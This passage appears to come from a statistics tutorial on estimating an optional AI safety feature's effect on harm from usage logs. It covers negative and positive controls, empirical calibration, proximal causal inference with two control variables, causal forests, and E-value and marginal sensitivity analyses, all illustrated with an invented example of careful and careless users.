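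The company should also report the largest bias the test could have missed, preferably in terms of harm. If hidden traits change harm and pasted secrets by the same percentage, a missed bias of 5% in pasted secrets would mean a bias in harm of about 0.4 per 1,000 for new users, whose harm rate without the feature is 8 per 1,000. The estimated effect of −2 per 1,000 is five times as large. The equal-percentage assumption may be wrong, so the company has to defend it too.

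### Partial controls and false alarms

Even a very precise negative control can miss a hidden cause of the harm if that cause doesn't also affect the control. How often people paste secrets may depend on how careful they are, but it probably depends little on whether their machine has access to a production database. If adopters and non-adopters are equally careful but adopters less often have such access, the control will show no difference, and the harm estimate will still be too favorable to the feature.

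Biases can also cancel. Suppose the scanner finds every secret that experienced adopters paste but only 60% of those that non-adopters paste, because it can't read some of the tools non-adopters use. The measured rate would then be 15 per 1,000 in both groups, even though the true difference is −10 per 1,000.

A negative-control outcome can also differ between groups when there is no hidden confounding. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that measurement error, missing data or the way people entered the sample can produce such a difference. In a deployment log, adopters might delete more of their sessions, which would also remove the pasted secrets in them. The company would be right to investigate the difference, but it would need to recover the missing records, because adjusting for more user traits would not replace them.

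A negative-control outcome may also have a cause that doesn't affect the harm. Some employers give developers a password vault and recommend the safety feature in the same training session. The vault reduces pasted secrets among adopters, but it might have no effect on whether an agent deletes a database. The negative-control test would then fail even if the harm estimate were correct.

Using several controls, each chosen for a particular hidden trait, makes these mistakes easier to spot. Pasted secrets could serve as a control for carelessness, and accidental deletions from commands people type themselves could serve as one for access to important systems, if the company can record them. But it isn't clear how to combine the results. Bots and colleagues warn that averaging results that point in different directions can hide bias suggested by the individual controls. One option they mention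 is to rank the controls in advance by how well each is likely to meet the requirements. The protocol should also state the expected direction of the bias and what counts as a pass.

### Running the same forest on the control

If the company used a causal forest to find subgroups, it may not know in advance where to test for bias. It can fit a second forest with the same traits and settings, using the control outcome in place of harm. It can reuse the model that predicts adoption, but it must replace the model that predicts harm with one that predicts the control outcome.

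If the control is valid, the feature has no effect on it for any kind of user. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* to test methods for estimating subgroup effects. Their data came from three randomized trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. They replaced the real outcome with one measured before the treatment, such as earlier earnings or a count of immune cells, so any effect that a method predicted was an error. No method was the most accurate in every trial.

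Random assignment removes confounding, so errors in randomized trials come from the estimation method and chance. In a usage log, hidden confounding adds more error. The tests from the previous section can show whether the forest's predictions for the negative-control outcome vary by more than noise.

In the invented example, the second forest would split on experience and estimate effects of 0 for new users and −10 for experienced ones. For a more direct check, the analyst keeps the original forest's ranking, which put experienced users first because they seemed to benefit most, and averages doubly robust scores for pasted secrets by rank. The top 40% of users have an apparent effect of −10 per 1,000, while the rest have none. The original forest has therefore ranked users by how much more careful the adopters among them are than the non-adopters.

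This check works only as well as the negative control does in each subgroup. New users might paste secrets because they don't yet know the risk, while experienced users might do it because they don't care. The same control could then reflect different hidden traits in different subgroups.

### Calibrating an estimate with many controls

With only one or two controls, the analyst can detect bias but learns little about how much it varies across outcomes. Schuemie and colleagues developed empirical calibration, in which the analyst uses dozens of controls to estimate a distribution of bias and then checks whether the main result would be unusual under that distribution.

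The analyst first estimates an effect for each control and takes the logarithm of the risk ratio or odds ratio, so that zero means no effect. The method assumes that the true biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates both numbers while allowing for the random error in each control. If the main estimate is y on the same scale, with standard error s, the usual test statistic is y ÷ s. The calibrated one is:

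calibrated z = (y − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

Subtracting μ removes the average bias, and adding σ² accounts for uncertainty about the bias in this particular estimate. A larger log reduces s but doesn't change σ. This matters for AI companies, whose logs may be so large that even a trivial bias is statistically significant.

Schuemie and colleagues tried this on three study designs from the medical literature. The first, a cohort design, asked whether a tuberculosis drug injures the liver, and compared patients who took it with similar patients who did not. The other two asked whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the stomach and upper gut. The case–control design compared earlier use of the drug among people with and without bleeding, and the self-controlled design compared each patient's risk at different times. The researchers then applied each design to other drugs that probably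 don't cause the harm being studied.

| Study design | Control drugs | Significant before calibration | Significant after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| Case–control | 46 | 33 | 5 |
| Self-controlled | 46 | 33 | 3 |

About two results in each row should have been significant by chance alone. The researchers calibrated each control using the bias estimated from all the other controls, so that the last column would be a fair test.

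In their case–control study, the odds ratio for sertraline was 2.2, with a p-value below 0.001. But the average bias, μ = 0.90, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5, so sertraline looked no worse than drugs that don't cause bleeding. After calibration, the p-value for sertraline was 0.71, while the result for the tuberculosis drug remained significant, with a p-value of 0.01.

The cohort design had almost no bias on average (μ = −0.05), but its σ was 0.54, so an individual estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. An analyst looking only at the average of the controls would have missed this variation.

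A more recent study shows the effect of calibration when the bias is much smaller. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 negative controls and found a typical bias of about 6%. Before calibration, ten of the controls were significant at a strict significance threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the controls and none of the eight skin diseases met that threshold.

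### How far to trust calibration

Calibration assumes that the bias in the main estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls, though individual controls don't have to match a particular study. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) shows why this assumption matters. An observational estimate combines the effect with an unknown bias. The feature has no effect on the control outcomes, so their estimates provide information about bias alone. The paper proves that adding these controls allows the observational data to contribute meaningfully to an estimate of the effect.

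Analysts cannot verify this from the data. A company could easily collect 50 controls that have little to do with why people adopt a safety feature. These controls would show almost no bias, and calibration would make a badly confounded result look trustworthy. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* found in simulations that calibration works best against unmeasured confounding, and less well when the controls are unsuitable. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, presents a version for cases where only some of the controls are valid.

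Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, also question the assumption of a normal distribution. In their tests, mild violations of the assumptions made calibration too cautious, while larger ones led to too many false findings. Nobody knows how large the violations are in real studies. They also found that calibration can substantially increase the number of real effects that a study misses, which Schuemie and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen called routine use premature and preferred to report random error and bias separately.

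In the invented example, calibration can miss a real effect. Suppose the company has 30 control outcomes for all users, with an average ratio of 0.8 between adopters and non-adopters and a σ of 0.2. For experienced users, the harm ratio is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, and calibration raises the p-value from almost zero to 0.16. This is an improvement, because the feature does nothing for them. But for new users, the harm ratio is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and the calibrated p-value is 0.75, so the test fails to detect a real 25% reduction in harm.

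The solution is to calibrate each subgroup with its own controls. If the controls for new users have an average ratio of 1 and a σ of 0.05, their result remains highly significant. If the controls for experienced users average 0.6, their apparent benefit disappears. This method requires enough cases of every control outcome in each subgroup, which is realistic only for large subgroups and common outcomes.

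Finding 30 suitable outcomes in an AI log may be difficult. Schuemie and colleagues used other drugs instead of other outcomes, and a software company could similarly use other settings, estimating the "effect" on harm of choosing a color theme, turning off notifications or changing the privacy options. The choice of color theme, like the last digit of a zip code, probably has too little to do with why users choose a safety feature. Users who change privacy options are more like those who choose a safety feature, but the company must be sure that these options don't affect harm or the chance that the log records it.

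For most companies, a few controls chosen for their clear links to the suspected hidden traits are more realistic than calibration. Calibration makes more sense for a company that evaluates many features on the same log and can reuse its controls.

### Positive controls

Negative controls can easily miss errors that make a real effect look smaller than it is. For example, a grader's false alarms make the relative reduction in harm look smaller, as described earlier. If they are equally common in both groups, a negative control will still show no difference.

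A positive control is an outcome on which the feature has a known effect. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook from a network of health data researchers, treats negative and positive controls as research questions with known answers. For a safety feature, the known effect might come from an earlier randomized experiment on a less serious type of harm. If the experiment found a 30% reduction and the log analysis finds 10%, the log analysis probably underestimates the feature's benefit.

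Suitable positive controls are rare, so researchers sometimes make synthetic ones by adding cases to a negative control. Doubling the number of cases among treated people, for example, creates a true risk ratio of 2. An analyst of a safety feature can instead delete half of the adopters' pasted secrets at random, which creates a true ratio of 0.5. For new users in the invented example, the rates become 10 per 1,000 for adopters and 20 for non-adopters, so the analysis recovers the correct ratio. For experienced users, they become 7.5 and 25, a ratio of 0.3, so the analysis exaggerates the benefit.

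A synthetic control is built from a negative control, so it has the same weaknesses. Bots and colleagues note that the method assumes the new outcome has the same measurement error as the original. But an automatic scanner may find pasted passwords very reliably while a model grading long transcripts misses much of the serious harm. To test the grader, the company needs examples of the harm itself, such as staged sessions in both modes in which an agent deletes a test database.

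## Correcting for hidden confounding with two kinds of negative control

In the invented example, the negative-control test showed hidden bias among experienced users. Adopters had 10 fewer accounts with a pasted secret per 1,000 than non-adopters, although the feature doesn't affect what people paste. But the test doesn't show how much of the apparent effect on harm, −4 per 1,000, comes from that bias. To estimate this, the company also needs a negative-control exposure, a variable related to the hidden confounder that does not itself affect the harm.

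### Why one control outcome is not enough

Carefulness, the hidden trait in the example, can change harm and pasted secrets by different amounts. Adopters have 6 cases of harm per 1,000 and non-adopters have 10, while their rates of pasted secrets are 15 and 25. If an analyst assumes that the bias has the same absolute size for both outcomes, the corrected effect is (6 − 10) − (15 − 25) = 6, so the feature appears to add 6 cases of harm per 1,000. If the analyst assumes that the bias is the same percentage for both, the feature appears to have no effect, because adopters' rate is 40% lower than non-adopters' rate for each outcome.

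The assumption of equal percentages holds here because careless users have three times the rate of careful users for both outcomes, but the company can't see this in its log. In another product, carelessness might triple the number of pasted secrets but barely change the risk of harm.

*A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) describes a severe case of this problem. In its simple model, a hidden trait influences the treatment, the outcome and one control outcome through straight-line relationships. Even an analyst who knows the form of every equation can't tell from the data whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome.

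### Using a control exposure to find the scale

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) gives an example from flu vaccine research, where the hidden trait is how well people look after their health. Hospital stays for injuries can serve as the control outcome. Annual checkups can serve as the control exposure, since they reflect the same health habits but are unlikely to prevent a hospital stay for flu.

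In the invented example, the control exposure is two-factor login, a setting that requires a code as well as a password. Suppose 40% of experienced non-adopters with two-factor login are careful, compared with 20% of those without it.

| Invented example, experienced non-adopters | Two-factor login | Password only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful share (not in the log) | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
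| Harm per 1,000 | 8.8 | 10.4 | −1.6 |
| Accounts with a pasted secret, per 1,000 | 22 | 26 | −4 |

Nobody in this table has the safety feature, and the login setting affects neither harm nor pasting. Both differences therefore come from carefulness. A change in the mix of users that lowers pasted secrets by 4 lowers harm by 1.6, so the ratio is 0.4. The company can now convert the difference in pasted secrets between adopters and non-adopters into a bias in harm:

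bias = 0.4 × (−10) = −4

corrected effect = −4 − (−4) = 0

This is the true effect on experienced users. In general:

corrected effect = harm gap by adoption − (harm gap by login ÷ secrets gap by login) × secrets gap by adoption

The company doesn't need to know how many users are careful or how closely login settings reflect carefulness. Per 1,000 accounts, careless users have 8 more cases of harm and 20 more pasted secrets than careful ones. The share of careless users differs by 20 percentage points between the two login groups, so the ratio of the groups' difference in harm to their difference in pasted secrets is (8 × 0.2) ÷ (20 × 0.2) = 0.4. The 0.2 cancels, so any other nonzero gap in the share of careless users would give the same ratio.

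Among new users, adopters and non-adopters paste secrets equally often, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at −2, which is also right. The company would now see that the feature helps new users but not experienced ones.

This calculation gives the effect on adopters because the ratio comes from non-adopters. Estimating the average effect across all users also requires the ratio among adopters, which can differ. If the feature cuts harm by a quarter for both careful and careless new users, the ratio among new adopters is 0.3.

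Including the two controls in an ordinary adjustment would work much less well. If login settings, pasting and harm are related only through carefulness, comparing experienced users with the same login setting and the same pasting record moves the estimate only from −4 to about −3.8, because each control is only weak evidence of whether a particular user is careful. The ratio works because it uses differences between large groups.

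### What the correction assumes

The login setting must have no effect of its own on harm. This is plausible if harm means that the agent deletes a database, but not if it includes damage by someone who has stolen the account. Suppose two-factor login prevents 1 case of harm per 1,000. The harm gap by login becomes −2.6, the ratio becomes 0.65, and the corrected effect becomes −4 + 6.5 = 2.5. An error of 1 per 1,000 in the harm gap by login thus becomes an error of 2.5 per 1,000 in the corrected effect, because adopters and non-adopters differ in pasted secrets by 2.5 times as much as the two login groups do.

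The method also requires that pasted secrets reflect every hidden cause that login settings and harm share. For example, some employers require two-factor login and also restrict what an agent may do, which would make the login setting look protective. The company can reduce this problem by using only accounts whose users are free to choose how they log in.

These requirements rule out many plausible choices. Saving a copy of the code before each task reflects carefulness, but it also makes accidents less damaging. Adoption in a later month can't affect harm today, and studies of air pollution use the next day's pollution for the same reason. But Shi and colleagues note that the outcome must not affect the later exposure, and harm today can affect later adoption, because users often adopt a safety feature when something has just gone wrong.

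The two controls together must reflect all the hidden confounding. If experienced adopters also have less access to production systems, and this lowers their harm by another 1 per 1,000 without affecting either control, the corrected effect will be −1 per 1,000 instead of 0.

The calculation also assumes that, as carefulness changes, the change in harm is proportional to the change in pasted secrets. This is always true when the only hidden trait has two levels, but people can be careful to different degrees. In one set of simulations, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen assumed a straight-line relationship when the true one was curved. In the worst case, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time with 500 observations but 47% with 1,500, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. The bias was still smaller than with ordinary regression.

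Shi and colleagues say that researchers must justify their controls with knowledge of the subject, because the data alone can't establish that the controls are valid. Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, prove for linear models that the hidden confounding the method is supposed to remove also amplifies the bias from invalid controls.

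A company with many candidate control exposures may not need all of them to be valid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) gives conditions under which the data determine the effect when fewer than half are invalid, even if the analyst doesn't know which ones.

### When the feature affects the control outcome

Suppose the feature's setup screen also warns people not to paste secrets, and 10% fewer adopters paste one as a result. Among new users, 18 per 1,000 adopter accounts then have a pasted secret, compared with 20 per 1,000 non-adopter accounts. The correction treats this difference of −2 as bias and gives an effect of −2 − 0.4 × (−2) = −1.2 per 1,000, which removes 40% of the feature's real benefit. For experienced users, the corrected effect is 0.6 instead of the true effect of 0, which makes the feature appear slightly harmful.

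Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, remove the feature's effect on the control before making the correction:

corrected effect = harm gap − ratio × (secrets gap − feature's effect on pasted secrets)

The company has to get the last number from outside the log, but a plausible range may be enough. If the warning prevents between 0 and 2 pasted secrets per 1,000 new adopters, and the gap in the log is −2, the feature's effect on harm is between −1.2 and −2.

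Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen use the same reasoning in a study of smoking during pregnancy. Babies of mothers who smoked were 150 grams lighter. The control exposure was the father's smoking, and the control outcome was the child's body mass index at age seven, which the mother's smoking might also affect. If it has no such effect, the babies are still 136 grams lighter after correction. For the corrected difference to be zero, smoking during pregnancy would have to lower the child's later body mass index by 1.5 points. Researchers suspect that smoking raises the index instead, so the conclusion that smoking reduces birth weight holds up well.

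### Earlier harm as the control

Difference-in-differences is a widely used method that compares how an outcome changes over time in two groups. It is a special case of the correction above, in which the control outcome is earlier harm and the ratio is 1. In the invented example, the gap between experienced adopters and non-adopters was −4 per 1,000 both before and after the feature was introduced, so the estimate is −4 − 1 × (−4) = 0.

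The difficult assumption is that the ratio is 1. Textbooks call it parallel trends, meaning that without the feature, harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Rohde and Hazlett show that this is equivalent to equal confounding before and after. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) makes the same point.

Suppose the underlying model improves and harm falls by half for everyone. Experienced adopters now have 3 cases per 1,000 and non-adopters have 5. Difference-in-differences gives −2 − (−4) = 2, so a useless feature appears to increase harm. Adding the login setting corrects this error. Among non-adopters, the harm gap by login setting is −0.8 now and was −1.6 earlier, a ratio of 0.5. The corrected effect is therefore −2 − 0.5 × (−4) = 0.

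Difference-in-differences also fails if people adopt the feature after a scare. If adopters had 14 cases per 1,000 in the earlier period, other users had 10, and both groups have 10 in the later period, the method estimates an effect of 0 − 4 = −4 cases per 1,000 even if the feature does nothing.

*Difference-in-Differences using Double Negative Controls and Graph Neural Networks* (2026) combines difference-in-differences with negative controls for cases where trends are parallel only among people with the same hidden traits.

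### Bridge functions and completeness

The ratio correction is the simplest form of proximal causal inference, which removes hidden confounding with two kinds of negative control, often called proxies. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that two suitable proxies can be enough to determine an effect without assuming straight-line relationships.

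Let U be the hidden trait, W the control outcome and V the control exposure. As before, Z is adoption, Y is harm and X stands for the recorded traits. If the log contained U, the analyst could compare users who were equally careful. Instead, the analyst looks for a function of W whose average matches harm without the feature at every level of U:

E[h(W, X) | U, X] = E[Y(0) | U, X]

This is called an outcome bridge function. The equation contains U, so the company can't solve it directly. But among non-adopters, V is related to harm and to W only through U, so the bridge must also satisfy an equation that the log can supply:

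E[Y − h(W, X) | V, X, Z = 0] = 0

For experienced non-adopters in the invented example, this gives one equation for each login group:

0.022 × h(1) + 0.978 × h(0) = 0.0088

0.026 × h(1) + 0.974 × h(0) = 0.0104

The solution is h(1) = 0.4 for accounts with a pasted secret and h(0) = 0 for the others. Among adopters, 15 accounts in 1,000 have a pasted secret, so the average of h is 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.006. Adopters would therefore have had 6 cases of harm per 1,000 accounts without the feature, the same rate they had with it.

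A bridge function only has to give the right averages for careful users and for careless ones, so its values aren't predictions for individuals. The value 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of people who paste a secret suffer harm. If pasting and harm are related only through carefulness, about 11 in 1,000 of the experienced non-adopters who paste a secret suffer harm.

The equations have only one solution if V carries enough information about W, a condition called completeness. It requires that if a function g satisfies E[g(W) | V = v, X, Z = 0] = 0 for every value v, then g(W) must be zero. Otherwise, the analyst could add g to the bridge and get a second bridge that fits the data equally well. When both controls are yes-or-no variables, completeness means that pasted secrets are more common in one login group than the other, given X and Z = 0, which the company can check.

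According to Miao and colleagues, each control must have at least as many categories as the hidden trait. If the trait divides users into three kinds, a single yes-or-no login setting is too coarse.

Some methods also use a treatment bridge, a function q of the control exposure whose average matches the probability of adoption at every level of U. It satisfies E[Z − q(V, X) | W, X] = 0, which involves only observed variables.

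### A causal forest with negative controls

The negative-control causal survival forest, which Gao and colleagues published in August 2026, uses both kinds of bridge to estimate subgroup effects. An ordinary causal forest subtracts predictions based on recorded traits from each user's harm and adoption. The new forest subtracts bridge functions instead, and chooses the effect τ(x) that minimizes this loss:

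Σᵢ [Rᵢ − τ(Xᵢ) (Zᵢ − q(Vᵢ, Xᵢ))]²

Here R is the outcome minus q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₀, where h₁ and h₀ are the outcome bridges with and without the feature. R also includes a correction for people who leave before the end of the study. The method has three steps:

1. Use cross-fitting to fit the bridges, a model of the time until harm and a model of when people leave.
2. Calculate the two residuals for each person.
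3. Grow a causal forest on all the residuals, using the recorded traits, the controls and the fitted predictions to find subgroups.

The researchers tested it in 264 simulated settings with 500 to 16,000 people and 2 to 40 recorded traits. The table gives the average root mean squared error for two kinds of effect.

| Method | Effect on average time without the event | Effect on probability of avoiding the event |
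|---|---|---|
| Forest that knows the hidden trait | 0.0516 | 0.0361 |
| Forest with bridges | 0.0994 | 0.0613 |
| Standard causal survival forest | 0.1211 | 0.0686 |
| Matched version without bridges | 0.1662 | 0.0788 |

All the methods had the control variables, but only the forest with bridges used them as negative controls. Its error for time without the event was 40% lower than the matched version's and 18% lower than the standard forest's.

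The 40% figure probably overstates the benefit of the bridges. In a further test, the researchers replaced their detailed model of when people leave with a single curve for everyone. The error without bridges fell from 0.1662 to 0.1214, while the error with bridges stayed almost the same, at 0.0996, so the bridges reduced the error by only 18%.

In the simulations, the researchers also generated both negative controls from the hidden trait, so the controls were valid by design. Jung and colleagues do the same in the proximal part of their benchmark. A company has no guarantee that login settings and pasted secrets are valid controls.

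The published algorithm fits the bridges with a logistic regression of adoption on V and X, and ordinary random forests that predict the outcome from W and X, rather than by solving the bridge equations. The results can be far from the true bridges. For experienced non-adopters in the invented example, ordinary regression predicts harm of about 11 per 1,000 for accounts with a pasted secret and 10 for the rest, while the true bridge values are 400 and 0. If login settings depend only on carefulness, the forest's loss gives an effect of about −3.8 for experienced users with these regressions and 0 with the true bridges.

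Gao and colleagues describe the logistic regression as a working model. It may have done well in their simulations because the controls were often much more informative. In the main version, a linear model using the controls and recorded traits explained 73% of the variation in the hidden trait. A company with weaker controls should solve the bridge equations directly, rather than rely on the regression.

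### The drug-interaction test

Gao and colleagues also tested the method on hospital records. Tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection, can damage the kidneys. Some drugs block CYP3A, the enzyme that breaks down tacrolimus, and doctors already know that this combination is dangerous. The researchers used administrative data and laboratory results from before treatment as controls.

In 2,257 records, the new forest estimated that adding a CYP3A blocker reduced the share of patients without acute kidney injury after seven days by 24.1 percentage points. The standard causal survival forest estimated a reduction of 11.8 points. For comparison, the researchers analyzed 1,398 records in which the added drug did not affect CYP3A. For these records, the new forest estimated a reduction of 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 14.0 to an increase of 1.7.

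The new forest detected a known danger and found no clear effect of the inert drugs. But the true size of the danger is unknown, so the larger estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The result for the inert drugs also doesn't rule out considerable bias, and the standard forest did at least as well on that comparison, with an estimate of 0.1 points and an interval from −4.1 to 4.7. A company could run a similar check by applying the whole correction to another outcome that the feature can't affect.

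### Limits of the method

When the hidden trait also changes how well the feature works, the forest estimates a weighted effect instead of the ordinary subgroup effect:

weighted effect at x = E[(Z − q)² × τ(X, U) | X = x] ÷ E[(Z − q)² | X = x]

Here τ(X, U) is the effect among users with the same recorded and hidden traits. Suppose the feature prevented 4 cases per 1,000 among careless experienced users and none among careful ones. Careless users make up 62.5% of experienced users, so the average effect would be −2.5 cases per 1,000. If login settings depend only on carefulness, the formula gives each careful user about 1.7 times as much weight as each careless one, and the forest's target would be −2.0. A company that used this number to decide where to extend the feature would understate the benefit.

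Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the data can't confirm whether the controls are valid. In a reanalysis of an HIV drug trial, they used immune cell counts from about 20 weeks into the trial as control outcomes, but the drugs may have changed those counts. They call their choice of controls exploratory. Two other choices gave a similar pattern by age but effects of different sizes.

Weak controls can also make the corrected estimate unreliable. In the invented example, the correction widens the 95% margin of error for experienced users from ±0.6 to about ±2.4 per 1,000, even with 400,000 accounts, mainly because the ratio is uncertain. Suppose instead that 28% of non-adopters with two-factor login are careful, compared with 24% of those without it. The true gaps between these two groups are then only −0.32 for harm and −0.8 for pasted secrets, and chance could easily make the measured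 gaps −0.7 and −0.4. The ratio would then be 1.75 instead of 0.4, and the corrected effect would be an increase of 13.5 cases per 1,000.

The same happens with more complicated bridges. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of the controls with the smallest singular value of a matrix that relates the two kinds of control. When this value is close to zero, very different bridges fit the data almost equally well, so small sampling errors can become large errors in the bridge. A penalty on large coefficients makes the estimates more stable but adds some bias.

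*Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026) warns that weak proxies can produce estimates that look precise but are biased. Huang and McCartan add that with weak proxies, an ordinary adjusted estimate can have a smaller average error than the corrected one, even when the proxies are valid and hidden confounding exists. Before using the correction, a company should publish the gap in the control outcome between the two control-exposure groups, with its confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the company can't get a reliable ratio from the log.

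More data doesn't help if the controls have lost information about the hidden trait. Gao and colleagues simulated controls whose average value could be the same at two different levels of the trait. The forest's error was higher than with ordinary controls at every sample size from 500 to 16,000, and 13% higher on average.

It isn't clear whether any published study has applied two negative controls to AI deployment logs. Gao and colleagues' real data are all clinical. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen studied air pollution and deaths in three American cities, and Huang and McCartan studied surveillance and protest in Communist Poland.

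## How much hidden confounding would overturn the result

The correction in the previous section needs two valid controls, which many logs don't contain. Without them, a company can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to erase its finding, and judge whether such a confounder is plausible. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. In an early example from the 1950s debate over smoking and lung cancer, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strongly a hidden trait would have to be associated with smoking to explain the link between smoking and the disease.

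### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a simple summary called the E-value. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded traits, to explain away the result. For a risk ratio R above 1:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. An E-value of 1 means no hidden confounding is needed to explain away the estimate. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect.

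| Invented example | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, adopters to non-adopters | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| E-value | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| E-value for the confidence limit | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| True effect per 1,000 | −2 | 0 |

The false finding has the higher E-value. The formula uses only the risk ratio, so hidden bias in the feature's favor raises the E-value by moving that ratio further from 1. A reader might also find 2.7 reassuring, because VanderWeele and Ding write that traits with a two- or three-fold association with both treatment and outcome are uncommon in medicine and social science.

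Carefulness is strong enough, as a formula from Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, shows. It gives the largest factor by which a hidden trait can distort a risk ratio:

bias factor = (a × d) ÷ (a + d − 1)

For a feature that seems protective, *a* is the share of non-adopters with a given level of the trait divided by the share of adopters with that level, using the level where this ratio is largest. *d* is the highest risk of harm at any level of the trait divided by the lowest. Among experienced users, 75% of non-adopters and 25% of adopters are careless, so *a* is 3. Careless users have 12 cases of harm per 1,000 and careful ones have 4, so *d* is also 3. The bias factor is (3 × 3) ÷ (3 + 3 − 1) = 1.8, and a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 would be enough to erase a risk ratio of 0.6. Among new users, carelessness is equally common in both groups, so *a*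 is 1 and carelessness causes no bias.

The E-value is the special case in which a and d are equal. If the company knows from incident reports that carelessness triples harm, it can set d to 3 and solve for a. To overturn the result among experienced users, carelessness would have to be 2.5 times as common in non-adopters as in adopters. Among new users, it would have to be 1.6 times as common. These numbers are more useful than the E-value because they describe a trait the company could measure in a survey.

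A larger log narrows the confidence interval, but it can't raise the E-value above the level set by the risk ratio. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies of breastfeeding. In one, breastfeeding was associated with a lower risk of childhood leukemia, with a p-value below 0.001 but a risk ratio of 0.80, which gives an E-value of 1.8. In the other, it was associated with a lower risk of ovarian cancer, with weaker statistical evidence (p = 0.006) but a risk ratio of 0.5, which gives an E-value of 3.4.

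### Criticism of E-values

Critics object that the E-value contains no information about which confounders exist or how common they are. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that it can mislead in either direction. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether painkiller use was linked to later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated 14 recorded traits as if they were all the confounders, so that they could hide some and see the effect.

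With all 14 traits hidden, the estimated risk ratio was 1.24 instead of 1.15, a bias of only 7%. The E-value was 1.79, but the actual values of a and d were 9.93 and 261, because they are calculated from the most extreme combinations of traits, however few people have them. With these values, the bias formula gave a lower limit of 0.13 for the true ratio, which is too low to be useful. Adjusting for the five most influential traits reduced the bias to below 1%, but the lower limit was still only 0.70.

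Several weak confounders create the same difficulty. Suppose three unrelated hidden traits each have values of 1.5 for a and d. If each trait multiplies the risk independently, their combined bias is at most 1.125³ = 1.42, less than the 1.67 needed to erase the result. Comparing the traits with the E-value of 2.7 for experienced users gives conflicting answers, because each value of 1.5 is well below it but their product, 1.5³ = 3.4, is above it.

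Researchers seem to find almost any E-value acceptable. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, reviewed 87 papers. The median E-value was 1.82 where authors thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it was likely.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, respond that authors should name the confounders they suspect and compare the E-value with known associations. Sjölander and Greenland accept the E-value as a quick check when the concern is one known trait. An optional safety feature usually involves several confounders, including the user's carefulness, the riskiness of the work and the employer's rules, so an E-value alone is poor support for a public claim.

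### Limiting how far hidden traits shift adoption

Another approach produces a range for the effect instead of a single threshold. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how much hidden traits can change the odds of adoption (the probability of adopting divided by the probability of not adopting). For recorded traits x and hidden traits u:

1 ÷ Γ ≤ (odds of adoption given x and u) ÷ (odds of adoption given x) ≤ Γ

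A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. A quarter of experienced users adopt the feature, so their odds of adopting it are 1 to 3. Among them, the odds are 1 to 1 for careful users and 1 to 9 for careless ones. Both differ from the group's odds by a factor of 3, so the true Γ for experienced users is 3. For new users, the true Γ is 1.

When harm is rare, adopters' harm rate without the feature must lie between the non-adopters' rate divided by Γ and that rate multiplied by Γ. For experienced users, the effect on adopters is therefore between 6 − 10Γ and 6 − 10 ÷ Γ per 1,000.

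| Assumed Γ | Effect on new adopters, per 1,000 | Effect on experienced adopters, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 1.2 | −3.6 to −0.7 | −6.0 to −2.3 |
| 1.5 | −6.0 to 0.7 | −9.0 to −0.7 |
| 3 | −18.0 to 3.3 | −24.0 to 2.7 |

The range first includes zero at a Γ of 1.33 for new users and 1.67 for experienced ones, so the false finding again looks more robust. The analyst still has to judge what Γ is plausible for each group, even with the machine learning method in *B-Learner* (2023), which estimates such bounds for users with any given traits.

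These ranges are wide because the model sets no limit on how strongly the hidden traits affect harm. The figure of −24 is possible only if a hidden trait triples the odds of adoption and users without it never suffer harm. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes another criticism, that a single unusual kind of user can determine Γ, and proposes limiting the average shift instead. Analysts also need to check which model a published Γ uses. An older model by Paul Rosenbaum compares two people with the same recorded traits, and under its definition Γ for careful and careless users would be 9.

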